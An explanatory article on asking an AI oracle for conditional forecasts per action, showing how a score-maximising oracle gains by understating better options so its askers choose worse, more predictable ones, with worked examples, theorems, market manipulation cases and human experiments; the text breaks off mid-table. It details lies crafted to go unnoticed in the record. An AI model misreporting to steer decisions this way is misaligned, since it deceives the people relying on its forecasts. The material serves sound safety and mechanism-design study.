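# Using an oracle's conditional predictions to choose actions, and its incentive to steer the choice

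## Asking an oracle what would happen under each option

A conditional prediction is a probability distribution over outcomes, given that somebody takes a stated action. For example, "If the company invests in wind power, it has a 40% chance of making a profit and a 60% chance of not making one." A person choosing among several actions can ask a capable forecaster for one such prediction per action, then take the action whose forecast looks best. The forecaster may be a human expert, a betting market or an AI system. An AI system that people use only to answer questions is called an *oracle*, and here its answers are probabilities. The *asker* is the person or body that questions the oracle and then acts. Economists call the asker the "decision maker" or "principal".

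This arrangement divides the work sensibly, with the oracle predicting the consequences of each action and the asker judging which consequences are good. But the asker can take only one of the actions, so only one of the predictions can ever be checked against what happens.

### Betting markets and confined AI

The idea of using conditional forecasts to make choices grew out of work on speculative markets and decision theory, separately from any concern with AI. Robin Hanson, then a graduate student in social science at Caltech, posted it on a short web page, *Policy Markets*, on 25 April 1996. His example was whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make war more likely. In one market, people bet on whether there will be a war, and all bets are cancelled if Clinton loses, so the odds estimate the probability of war if he wins. A second market cancels all bets if Clinton wins, so its odds estimate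 the probability of war if he loses. A voter would want to know the difference between the two probabilities.

Hanson also described a version that needs no cancelling. Traders buy and sell two assets. One pays a dollar if Clinton wins and war follows, and the other pays a dollar if Clinton wins, whether or not war follows. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 60 cents, the implied probability of war given a Clinton win is 6/60, or 10%.

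The idea had its present name by October 1999, when Hanson gave a talk called *Decision Markets*. One of its examples was expected crime given gun control. In later theory, a decision market is a set of conditional prediction markets, one for each action, whose prices determine the action taken. Conditional markets were already running in 1996, when the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, let people trade on each party's share of the presidential vote given each possible Republican nominee. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) used those prices to show how such markets could support a decision. Looking back after thirty years, Hanson wrote in *My Best Idea* (2026) that it had been hard to find organisations willing to experiment, and that trials had begun only in the last few years.

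AI safety research took up question-answering for a different reason. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future according to goals that might be flawed. One way to limit that power is to build a system that only answers questions. They found that even this design raises considerable difficulties. An obvious one is that even a perfectly boxed system can affect the world, because people read its answers and act on them.

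Later papers connected the two lines of work. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) observed that the formulas economists use to reward human forecasters could also be the objective for an oracle AI. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) studied conditional predictions as a way to use such systems safely.

### The procedure step by step

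*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) explains the procedure using the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy.

1. The asker draws up a *menu*, the finite set of actions about which it wants predictions, and a finite list of outcomes. Exactly one action will be taken and exactly one outcome will occur.
2. The oracle reports a probability distribution over the outcomes for every action on the menu.
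3. A *decision rule*, which the asker has fixed beforehand, turns the reported predictions into an action, or into a probability for each action.
4. The asker carries out the action, and one outcome occurs.
5. The asker scores the oracle's forecast for that action against that outcome.

The report in step 2 is a table with one row for each action:

| | Profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
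| Wind | 2/5 | 3/5 |

Each row adds up to one, but the columns need not, because each row describes what would happen under a different action and the company will take only one. The most natural decision rule is the *max rule*, which is to always take the action with the best reported prediction. Under the max rule, a company that prefers profit to loss invests in solar. It then learns whether solar made money, but never whether the 2/5 for wind was right.

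A little notation makes the incentives exact. Write $P$ for the table that the oracle reports and $Q$ for the table that it believes. $P(a)$ is the reported row for action $a$, and $Q(a,\omega)$ is the probability that the oracle really assigns to outcome $\omega$ if the asker takes action $a$. $R(P,a)$ is the probability with which the decision rule selects $a$ after seeing $P$. If $S$ is the formula that scores a row against an outcome, the oracle's expected score is

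$$\sum_{a}\sum_{\omega} R(P,a)\,Q(a,\omega)\,S(P(a),\omega).$$

Each term is the probability that an action and an outcome occur together, multiplied by the score the oracle would then get. Under the max rule, $R(P,a)$ is one for a single action and zero for the rest, so the sum reduces to the expected score on that action's row. The report $P$ affects this score in two ways, because it contains the forecast being scored and also influences, through $R$, which forecast is scored.

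The model assumes that the oracle tries only to maximize its expected score and that it knows both the decision rule and the scoring formula before it answers. It has no preference between solar and wind as such. Economists have also studied advisers with a stake in the decision, but in the setting of Chen and colleagues, any motive to mislead must come from the scoring.

### Paying for accuracy

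A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards a forecast according to the outcome observed. Two are standard. Let $p$ be the reported distribution, with $p_i$ the probability it gives to outcome $i$. If $i$ occurs, the logarithmic rule pays

$$S(p,i)=\ln p_i$$

and the quadratic rule pays

$$S(p,i)=2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

The highest possible logarithmic score is zero, which an oracle gets by giving the actual outcome a probability of one. The score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the negative of this score is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models to predict text. The quadratic score is a rescaled form of the Brier score used in weather forecasting, and its penalties are bounded.

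Suppose the oracle believes that solar has a 2/3 chance of profit, and that solar is certain to be chosen. Under the logarithmic rule, the oracle gets its highest expected score by honestly reporting 2/3. That score is $\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13$, about −0.637. Exaggerating to 90% lowers it to about −0.838, because the rule would heavily penalize the oracle if solar made a loss, which has a 1/3 chance of happening. Hedging with a report of 50% gives about −0.693.

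A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if reporting one's true beliefs is the only way to get the highest expected score. A flat payment of five dollars for any forecast is proper, since honesty never lowers the payment, but it isn't strictly proper because it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest.

For the quadratic rule the property takes one line of algebra to show. If the oracle believes $q$ and reports $p$, its expected score is $2\sum_j p_jq_j-\sum_j p_j^2$, which rearranges to

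$$\sum_j q_j^2-\sum_j (p_j-q_j)^2 .$$

The second sum measures the distance between the oracle's report and its belief, and is zero only when they are equal. So the oracle does best by reporting $q$. That leaves the first sum, which the oracle's choice of report does not affect as long as the report cannot change $q$.

That first sum is larger when $q$ is lopsided than when it is even. An honest forecaster therefore expects a better score on a predictable event than on an unpredictable one, however good its judgement. With two possible outcomes the expected scores of an honest forecaster are these:

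| Probability of the likelier outcome | Logarithmic rule | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0.500 |
| 60% | −0.673 | 0.520 |
| 67% | −0.637 | 0.556 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.820 |
| 99% | −0.056 | 0.980 |

A forecaster who correctly says 50% about a fair coin expects a worse score than one who correctly says 90% about something that happens nine times in ten. This holds beyond the two formulas. By a 2007 theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, every strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function whose value at $q$ is the honest forecaster's expected score. If the rule treats all outcomes alike, the function is lowest where all outcomes are equally likely and rises towards certainty. Hudson makes the claim for all strictly proper rules, which is slightly too broad, because a rule stays strictly proper if we add a bonus whenever a particular outcome occurs,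 and a large enough bonus moves the lowest point.

None of this is harmful with an ordinary forecaster. A meteorologist may score better in a dry season than in a changeable one, but cannot make the season dry.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Strictly proper scoring guarantees honesty only when the forecast doesn't affect the event. A *performative prediction* is one whose announcement changes the probability of what it predicts. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which studied machine-learning models whose use changes the data they are later applied to. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that some performative predictions are self-fulfilling, while others make themselves inaccurate.

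Take a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues give this case an explicit formula: if the newspaper prints the probability $p$, the true probability of a run becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of those three forecasts is exactly right once published. The paper calls such a forecast a *fixed point* and uses it as the standard of honesty, since it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it. By that standard, three incompatible forecasts are all honest, and whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail depends on which one the newspaper prints.

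The scoring rule favors some of these fixed points over others. With the logarithmic rule, the 60% forecast has an expected score of −0.673, while 10% and 90% each have −0.325. An oracle that takes its own influence into account can score higher by leaving the fixed points. The highest expected score under this formula, about −0.252, comes from reporting roughly 97%, after which the true probability of a run is about 94%. This forecast overstates the danger and makes a run very likely, yet its expected score is higher than that of any honest answer, even though the rule is strictly proper.

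Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one fixed point in which some other report scores better. Under fairly mild smoothness conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero or one. The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, errors above 5 to 10% were common, but these were toy settings that provide little evidence about how often real forecasts have such influence.

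Conditional questions seem to avoid the problem of forecasts influencing their own outcomes. A forecast affects the world through what people do in response to it, so the asker can specify that response in the question. In Hudson's causal terms, conditioning on the reaction closes the path from the prediction to the outcome. For example, a central bank, rather than a newspaper, might privately ask the oracle for the probability of a run if it guarantees all deposits tomorrow, and for the probability if it does nothing. Depositors never see either number, so once the bank has guaranteed the deposits, the chance of a run is the same whether the oracle said 5% or 50%. In the notation above, $Q(a,\omega)$ does not depend on $P$. Each row of the table is therefore an ordinary forecasting problem, the kind that strictly proper rules were designed for.

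This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the choice of action. If the figures leak, or are the public prices of a decision market, depositors can react to them directly. The description of the action must also be precise enough to specify everything the asker might do differently after reading the forecast.

A *counterfactual oracle* predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction, which is the special case where the response is to ignore the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, get this by hiding the answer from everyone on a few randomly chosen occasions. An automatic system scores the answer on those occasions, and the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer.

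In a test of the design, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Unread forecasts had no effect, but published ones were partly self-fulfilling, because publication changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero only on unread forecasts. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have remained correct after publication. The forecast of 6 was honest, but it described what would happen if nobody read it.

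An asker choosing between actions usually needs a forecast of what would happen under each one. Conditioning then prevents each forecast from influencing the outcome it predicts. But the asker's choice still depends on what the oracle reports, so an oracle that expects a better score on a more predictable action can gain by misreporting so that the asker picks that action.

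## Why an oracle scored for accuracy gains by steering the choice

*Steering* means misreporting conditional predictions so that the asker takes a different action. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, two computer scientists, gave a minimal example of it in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). An asker must take action A or action B and wants a success. The oracle believes that A has a 50% chance of success and B a 25% chance. The asker follows the max rule and pays the oracle by the logarithmic rule. These are three of the reports the oracle could make:

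| Report for A | Report for B | Action taken | True chance of success | Oracle's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.562 |
| 50% | 51% | B | 25% | −0.703 |

The first row is the honest report. The asker takes A, and the oracle expects the score of someone forecasting a fair coin, $\ln 0.5$. In the second row the oracle understates A and tells the truth about B. The asker takes B, and the oracle expects $0.25\ln 0.25+0.75\ln 0.75$, which is higher. The lie halves the asker's chance of success and costs the oracle nothing, because nobody ever finds out how A would have gone. Any figure for A below 25% would do equally well. (Othman and Sandholm print the two scores as 0.70 and 0.756, because they use base-10 logarithms and add 1. That changes the scale but not the order.)

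In the third row, the oracle gets B chosen by exaggerating B's chances, but it does worse than if it had been honest because the exaggerated forecast is the one that is scored. In this example, steering improves the oracle's score only if it understates the better action's chances and keeps its forecast for the worse action roughly accurate.

The incentive to steer doesn't depend on using a logarithmic score. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) reworked the example with a score equal to minus the squared error, and got −0.25 for honesty and about −0.19 for steering. In their everyday version, traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster who announces a terrible jam on Route A sends every driver to Route B, scores well there, and loses no points for the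 false alarm.

The asker can't detect steering from the oracle's track record. If the asker faces the same choice a hundred times, the steering oracle forecasts a 25% chance of success for B each time, and B succeeds about 25 times, so the record looks perfect. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct because it is right about every action the asker might actually take given the forecast. It is not counterfactually correct, which would require it to be right about the other actions too.

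### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to an oracle that maximizes its expected score. A forecaster that simply reports its beliefs will not steer the choice, even if steering would greatly raise its score. Whether trained models behave like score maximizers or like forecasters that report their beliefs is a separate question.

The oracle must also know how its report affects the choice. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) assumes a risk-neutral expert who knows the decision rule exactly. In practice, an oracle would need to know much less. In the example above, it knows enough to steer the choice if it has learned that askers avoid actions with bad forecasts.

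For the oracle to gain by steering, its report must also be able to change the decision. If a company has already signed the contract for a solar plant, an oracle asked about solar and wind gains nothing by making solar look worse. It still has the usual incentive to be accurate about solar, but none to be accurate about wind.

The oracle favors B only because B's result is easier to predict. It doesn't need to be malicious or to plan beyond the present question.

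### Honesty about every action is too much to ask

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring formula is strictly proper for the whole table under any deterministic decision rule, meaning any rule that always responds to the same table with the same action. The result can be shown with a short counting argument, and it rules out the strongest fix an asker could want from a better formula.

1. Take two actions, and let the reported chance of success for each be 25%, 50% or 75%. That makes nine possible tables.
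2. A deterministic rule assigns one action to each table, so it must assign the same action to at least five of the nine. Call that action A.
3. Those five tables contain at most three different figures for A. So at least two of them give the same figure for A and differ only about B. Call these two tables $T_1$ and $T_2$.
4. Suppose the oracle believes $T_1$. Whether it reports $T_1$ or $T_2$, the asker takes A. Strict properness requires that reporting $T_1$ has the higher expected score.
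5. Now suppose that it believes $T_2$. The asker still takes A after either report, and A's true chance of success is the same as before. So the two expected scores are the same two numbers, but strict properness now requires that $T_2$ has the higher one.

The requirements in steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The argument doesn't depend on the formula's details, so it covers even elaborate formulas that score the whole table at once. The counting gets easier with more actions. Chen and Kash extended the result to decision rules that randomize among some actions and exclude others, if the oracle can change its figures for an excluded action without changing the rule's probability of choosing any action. They left open whether strictly proper scoring is possible for the remaining rules that sometimes exclude an action.

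This first theorem is not very damaging, because a company that builds the solar plant may not care whether the figure for wind was a little off, as long as solar was the better choice. So Othman and Sandholm defined a weaker standard, under which scoring is *quasi-strictly proper* if it strictly rewards honesty about the action taken and never rewards lying about the others. In Chen and Kash's version, the true table must score at least as high as any other report, and strictly higher than any report that misstates an action the asker might then take.

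Chen and Kash had to fix the original definition because it mishandled ties. If the oracle believes that two actions each have a 50% chance, it can report 40% for one, get the other chosen, and expect the same score. The original definition counted this harmless lie as a failure of the scoring rule.

### Why symmetric scores fail under the max rule

Only some scores meet the weaker standard under the max rule. Steps 4 and 5 above, with "higher" replaced by "at least as high", show that the two expected scores must be equal. So an honest oracle's expected score can depend only on the action taken and its row, not on what the oracle reported about the other actions. With two outcomes and the same formula for every action, we can write that score as $h(p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the action taken succeeds.

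Suppose A has probability $p$ of success and B has a smaller probability $q$, above zero. An honest oracle has expected score $h(p)$. An oracle that reports A as worse than $q$ and tells the truth about B has expected score $h(q)$. Honesty does at least as well only if $h(p)\ge h(q)$, and this must hold for every such pair, so $h$ can never decrease. A score that strictly rewards honesty about the action taken also makes $h$ strictly convex, so $h$ can't stay constant over any interval. Under the max rule, quasi-strictly proper scoring therefore requires an honest oracle's expected score to rise with the probability of success.

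Neither of the two standard scores satisfies this. Both are *symmetric*, meaning that a forecaster who gave a success 80% gets the same score when it happens as one who gave a failure 80% when that happens, so $h(p)=h(1-p)$. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, honest forecasts of 25% and 75% both have an expected score of −0.562. A function with equal values at $p$ and $1-p$ isn't strictly increasing, so no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. Asymmetric rules that give higher scores for success can be, but the asker then has to build its preferences into the scoring rule.

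According to Hudson, an asker would insist on a symmetric score because it requires no ranking of the outcomes. The oracle's designers can reward accuracy alone and leave all the value judgements to whoever reads the forecasts. This matters for AI systems because specifying what people value is one of the hardest parts of making them safe. The theorem shows that under the max rule, with a single forecaster, rewarding accuracy and judging outcomes are not completely separate.

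Under a symmetric score with two outcomes, an honest oracle's expected score depends only on how far the chance of success is from 50%, and it rises with that distance. The oracle therefore gains by steering the asker from a better action to a worse one exactly when their chances of success add up to less than 100%. It gains if the chances are 60% and 30%, because 30% is farther from 50%, but not if they are 80% and 30%. If every option has a better than even chance, the best action is also the most predictable, so the oracle doesn't gain by steering the asker away from it. If every option has a worse than even chance, the worst action is the most predictable, and the oracle gains most by getting it chosen.

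Chen and Kash's construction of quasi-strictly proper scores covers the decision rule that takes the action whose reported probability is farthest from 50%. For this rule, their method gives the score $\tfrac14-(\text{error})^2$, which is the ordinary symmetric squared-error score plus a constant. The oracle then does best by reporting its true beliefs. Symmetric scoring therefore elicits honest answers from a single oracle if the asker wants the most predictable action, which is also the action that gives the oracle its best expected score.

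More outcomes do not help. Suppose a project can end in profit, break even or make a loss, and the asker must choose between these two:

| | Profit | Break even | Loss | Honest logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project M | 35% | 30% | 35% | −1.096 |
| Project R | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.898 |

The asker prefers M, but the oracle scores better if the asker takes R. The oracle can steer the asker to R by reporting that M has a 90% chance of a loss.

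The example follows a general method. It pairs R with a better row that becomes R when two outcomes swap probabilities, here 60% profit, 30% break even and 10% loss. M is the average of the two rows. Because the score is symmetric, the two rows have the same honest score, and because $h$ is strictly convex, M has a lower one. An asker who judges rows by expected utility always ranks M above R. So whenever such an asker values two outcomes differently, there are pairs of actions for which a symmetric score gives the oracle a higher expected score if the asker takes the worse action.

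### An action that is certain to fail

If an oracle can predict with certainty that action C will fail, it would get a perfect score if it could forecast that failure and have the asker take C. But under the max rule, the asker won't choose C after an accurate forecast of 0% unless every other action also gets 0%. It seems that the oracle can't steer the asker towards the worst possible action, because it would have to forecast that action accurately to score well.

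The oracle can steer the asker to C with a forecast close to C's true chance of success, which is zero. It reports a 1% chance of success for C and less than 1% for every other action. The asker takes C, which fails, and the oracle scores $\ln 0.99$, or −0.010, on the logarithmic rule and 0.9998 out of a possible 1 on the quadratic rule. An honest forecast for an action with a 99% chance of success has an expected score of only −0.056 on the logarithmic rule and 0.980 on the quadratic rule. So the oracle gains by steering the asker away from an action that nearly always works. Under the logarithmic rule, the asker's best action would need about a 99.87% chance of success for an honest forecast to score equally well.

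The oracle can also go below 1%. If it reports 0.1% for C and smaller figures for the rest, its logarithmic score rises to −0.001. Each smaller figure for C improves the score further, so there is no best report.

Unlike in the example with A and B, the oracle now also lies about the action taken, but the lie is so small that it is hard to detect from the record. Suppose the asker takes such an action a hundred times, each time with a forecast 1% chance of success, and it fails every time. Even if the forecasts were accurate, a hundred failures in a row would happen about 37% of the time.

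### An asker who can refuse, or who knows something already

Few real askers would accept this. A company whose best project has a 1% chance of success would normally reject all of its options. Being able to refuse does help, but its effect depends on what score the oracle gets when the asker refuses.

If the asker refuses every action and doesn't score the oracle, the oracle in effect gets zero. Under the logarithmic rule, zero is a perfect score, so the oracle gains by reporting that every action is hopeless. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, an honest forecaster expects at least 0.5, so the oracle does better if the asker acts. If every action has a 20% chance of success and the asker refuses anything below 30%, an oracle that inflates one action's figure to 30% expects 0.66 instead of zero. Adding a constant to a score doesn't change an ordinary forecaster's incentives, but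 here it determines whether the oracle overstates or understates the actions' chances.

The asker could instead request a forecast for doing nothing and score that too. Doing nothing is then one more action to choose from, and the same incentive to steer the choice applies. Since the results of doing nothing are often the easiest to predict, the oracle may well have a reason to make every proposed change look bad.

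Suppose the score for a refusal is so low that the oracle always prefers that some action be taken. The asker acts only on predictions at or above a certain floor. To get a bad action chosen, the oracle must report at least the floor for it, and the asker will score that inflated figure. In the example with A at 50% and B at 25%, plus the hopeless action C, honesty gets A chosen and has an expected logarithmic score of −0.693 throughout. The other expected scores are as follows.

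| Floor | Steering to B | Steering to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.562 | as close to 0 as the oracle likes |
| 30% | −0.569 | −0.357 |
| 40% | −0.612 | −0.511 |
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 |

A floor of 30% barely reduces the gain from steering to B. The gain disappears only at 50%, and with two outcomes this is true of every menu. To be chosen, an action with a true chance below 50% would need a report of at least 50%, whose expected score is at most $\ln 0.5$. An honest forecast for any action above the floor does at least that well. If the oracle also gets $\ln 0.5$ for a refusal, it has no reason to inflate its reports when every action has less than an even chance. So the asker gets honest advice, but has to give up every action with less than an even chance. A doctor whose best treatment works 40% of the time could not use this scheme. The argument also depends on there being only two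 outcomes.

The asker's own knowledge works much like a floor. Suppose the asker is sure from past experience that A succeeds at least 40% of the time, and treats any lower report for A as 40%. To get B chosen, the oracle must now report slightly more than 40% for B, which gives it an expected score of about −0.612. This is still higher than its expected score for reporting honestly. But the main lie is now about the action that gets tested, rather than the untested one. Over many decisions, B will succeed 25% of the time on forecasts of just over 40%, and an asker who keeps records will eventually notice the gap.

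In these cases, the oracle misreports its forecast even for the action taken. Boeken and colleagues proved that for any ordinary score, such as the logarithmic or the quadratic, there is some decision rule under which such misreporting raises the oracle's expected score. This remains true when each action's true probabilities don't depend on the forecast, and even when every action has some chance of being taken. An asker who uses one of these scores must therefore consider the decision rule as well.

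If the oracle is unsure what the asker knows, it can't be certain that a lie will work. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the asker will ignore the report and take A regardless. Its lie about A may then be tested, so it has a reason to tell the smallest lie that works, such as 24%. With B reported honestly at 25%, its expected score is −0.591, well above the −0.693 it would expect from honesty. In this example, the chance that the asker takes A anyway would have to exceed about 45% for honesty to score better on average.

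An asker who understands this incentive still can't safely treat a low figure for A as a sign that the oracle is lying, because sometimes A really is bad. An oracle that believes 50% for A and 25% for B can report 20% for A and 25% for B, which is also what an honest oracle would report if A's chance were 20%. If the asker takes B, it will succeed a quarter of the time in both cases, so the outcomes don't reveal the lie either. Since the reports are identical, an asker that takes B when the report is honest will also take B when the oracle is lying.

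### What steering is not

Steering resembles several other ways in which a forecast can mislead, and the remedies are different.

A steering oracle changes only the choice between A and B. B has a 25% chance of success whatever the oracle reports, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast, such as the newspaper's prediction of a bank run, changes the probability of the event it predicts.

Solving one of the two problems can leave the other unsolved, even within one question. Boeken and colleagues describe health officials who order social distancing if a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid-19 infections. In their stylised version, distancing always prevents the wave, and without distancing the wave always comes. No single forecast can then be right, because a forecast above 50% prevents the infections and any other forecast lets them happen. If the officials instead ask for the chance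 of many infections with distancing and without it, the correct answers are 0% and 100%. Conditioning ensures that an honest answer exists, but whether the oracle has a reason to give it depends on the scoring and the decision rule.

Steering is also different from lying for the sake of an outside goal. A consultant who owns shares in a wind-turbine maker has a reason to talk down solar. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with advisers like this, who benefit directly from the decision and so have a clear incentive to misreport even if nobody scores them. An asker who knows exactly what stake the adviser has can design payments to offset it. The steering oracle has no such stake, so paying it a flat fee would remove its reason to steer, along with its reason to be accurate, whereas a consultant paid a flat fee would still gain by recommending wind.

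Finally, an oracle can influence a decision without misreporting anything, if the question has more than one honest answer. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally honest. An oracle that picks the 90% forecast does great harm, but it isn't steering, because it has reported what it believes will happen. A conditional question can also have several honest answers if it describes the action loosely. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant, without saying what he would order there. A forecast that he won't enjoy his lunch at one of them may lead him to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast correct. A scoring rule that perfectly rewarded honesty would not prevent this, since the forecast was honest.

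## Why a market of forecasters does not remove the incentive

A lone oracle can steer the choice because nobody contradicts it. In a decision market, many forecasters trade on how likely each action is to succeed, and anyone who spots a false price should be able to profit by correcting it. This works fairly well when people bet on events that the prices don't influence, but when the prices also determine the action, the way the market pays traders gives them a reason to misreport.

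### Paying traders for improving the price

The standard design is Hanson's *market scoring rule*. The asker opens a market for each action at a starting price, interpreted as that action's chance of success. Traders arrive one after another, and each may replace the current prediction with her own. After the outcome, each trader gets the score of her own prediction minus the score of the one she replaced, so she gains by improving the forecast and loses by making it worse. The scores in between cancel when we add up the payments, so the asker pays only the last prediction's score minus the opening one's, however many people trade.

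In practice, traders buy and sell shares. A share in action A pays one dollar if A succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the asker takes a different action, the market voids every trade in A and refunds the money. An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price, raising it as people buy and lowering it as they sell. In the simplest version, the price rises by one cent for every hundredth of a share bought. This is equivalent to scoring each prediction by minus half its squared error.

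A trader therefore earns money only if the asker takes an action whose price she has moved towards the truth. So she wants the asker to take the action whose price she has corrected most, whether or not it is the best one.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time.

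| | Market price | Trader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60% | 70% |
| Developer B | 80% | 80% |

If the trader only corrects A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B. The trader earns nothing, because the market voids her trades in A and B's price was already correct. But if she also sells shares in B until its price falls below 70%, the manager hires A. With the simple market maker, the trader has bought a tenth of a share in A at an average price of 65 cents a share. She believes a share is worth 70 cents, so she expects to make half a cent. Her false trades in B cost her nothing, because the market voids them. The manager has hired someone with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of someone with an 80% chance.

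Competition offers some protection. Suppose the first trader leaves B at 69%, and a second trader also believes that B has an 80% chance. The second trader can buy B back up to 80%, which gets B hired and earns her about 0.6 cents. The first trader loses the same amount, because her sale of B now counts. So she can safely understate B only if she trades last or if nobody else knows B's true chance. An AI system that was much better informed than the other traders could safely understate B even if it traded early.

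### Exaggerating the worse action

Othman and Sandholm found a manipulation that later traders have no reason to undo. Two actions have prices of 0.8 and 0.2, but their true chances of success are 0.8 and 0.75. A trader who corrects the second price to 0.75 earns nothing, because the asker still takes the first action.

The last trader instead pushes the second price just above 0.8, and the asker takes the second action. With the simple market maker, the trader expects to gain 0.15125 dollars by moving the price from 0.2 to 0.75 and to lose 0.00125 dollars by moving it from 0.75 to 0.8. Her expected profit is about 0.15 dollars, and the asker's chance of success falls from 80% to 75%.

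Suppose instead that another trader arrives and sees that the second price is too high. If he lowers it to 0.75, the asker goes back to the first action, the market voids his trade, and he earns nothing. He can earn the 0.00125 only if he also pushes the first action's price below 0.75, which leaves the asker with the worse action. So a well-informed rival who cares only about money has no reason to return the asker to the better action.

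The example doesn't depend on the simple market maker. Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule, no scoring formula makes honest trading always the best strategy. To see why, suppose that A's price is correct, B's price is far too low, and B's true chance is only slightly below A's. An honest trader earns nothing. A trader who pushes B's price just above A's gets B chosen, and she earns money under any continuous, strictly proper score because she has replaced a badly wrong forecast for B with one that is almost right.

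An asymmetric score that rewards success more than failure can keep a single oracle honest about the action taken. This method fails in a market because each trader's payment is the difference between two scores on the same action. A bonus for success raises both scores equally, so it cancels out.

Chen and colleagues extended the result from the max rule to every decision rule without full support, meaning every rule that sometimes gives an action zero probability. As with a single oracle, no formula can strictly reward honesty about an action the asker is sure not to take. The asker must therefore choose partly at random to strictly reward honesty about every action in a market.

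### How much harm the pricing rule allows

The pricing rule affects how bad an action can be before a trader loses money by exaggerating its chance of success. To lift B's price above A's, she buys shares in B at rising prices. She profits on the shares bought below B's true chance of success and loses on the rest, so she comes out ahead if her average price is below that chance.

With the simple market maker, the average price is halfway between B's old price and A's price. Since the old price can't be below zero, the exaggeration is profitable only if B's chance of success is more than half of A's. If A would succeed 80% of the time, the asker may end up with an action that succeeds only slightly more than 40% of the time, but not 40% or less.

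The logarithmic market maker, which applies the logarithmic score, has no such limit. As a price approaches zero, the number of shares needed to raise it by one cent grows without bound, so a trader can buy many very cheap shares before reaching the expensive ones. Suppose that A has a 90% chance and the correct price, while B has a 30% chance but a price of 0.1%. On the standard scale, pushing B to 90% takes about 9.1 shares and costs $2.30, or 25 cents a share. Each share is worth 30 cents on average, so the trader expects to make about 43 cents, and the asker's chance of success drops from 90% to 30%. With a low enough starting price for B, a trader can profit this way whenever B has some chance of success and A isn't certain. But that price must be far below B's true chance. In this example, exaggeration is unprofitable if B's price starts above about 0.4%.

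Othman and Sandholm looked for market makers that keep manipulation to a minimum. A market maker can reduce manipulation by selling more shares per one-cent rise in price when the price is high than when it is low, so that the expensive shares count for more in the average price. If the number of shares per cent is proportional to the price, the asker can lose at most a third of A's chance of success. If it is proportional to the square of the price, the limit is a quarter. Steeper rules reduce the loss further, but they pay very little for correcting low prices, so an asker whose options are all unlikely to succeed would learn little.

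These limits apply only to exaggeration. No pricing rule prevents a trader who is certain to move last from pushing A's price down for free, as in the hiring example.

### Markets that void no trades

Since voided trades let a trader lie without losing money, an asker might prefer a market that settles every trade, such as Hanson's two-asset version from 1996. But one of its assets pays a dollar whenever the asker takes B, so traders can bet on the choice. If that asset costs ten cents, a trader who buys it and then gets the asker to choose B collects a dollar, even if she has no special knowledge of B's chances. And once everyone can foresee the asker's choice, both assets for every other action are worth nothing, so the ratio of their prices no longer gives a forecast for that action.

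A market on the outcome alone can fail in the same way as the health officials' single Covid forecast. Suppose a board replaces a project's manager whenever the market price of success is below 50%, and a new manager would raise the chance of success from 30% to 70%. No price is then accurate, because a price below 50% raises the chance to 70% and any other price leaves it at 30%. The board also could not learn from one price what each action would do.

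### What human traders did

The theorems concern traders who calculate their best strategy. Two online experiments in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested whether people behave this way. Each round had two urns of 100 balls, and each urn held either 32 or 68 black balls. An automated asker, whose goal was to draw a black ball, consulted two markets, one for each urn, that used the logarithmic market maker. The traders knew the contents of both urns.

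The researchers made manipulation easy. They excluded nearly half of the candidates for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. In about half of the rounds, the trader could earn more if the asker drew from the worse urn. In those rounds, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

In the first experiment, each participant traded alone for eight rounds under one of four decision rules. The last column below shows how often the worse urn finished with the higher price.

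| How the asker chose | Participants | Worse urn priced higher |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 67 | 17.4% |
| Tossed a coin | 85 | 18.9% |
| Favored the higher price, with some randomness | 134 | 21.5% |
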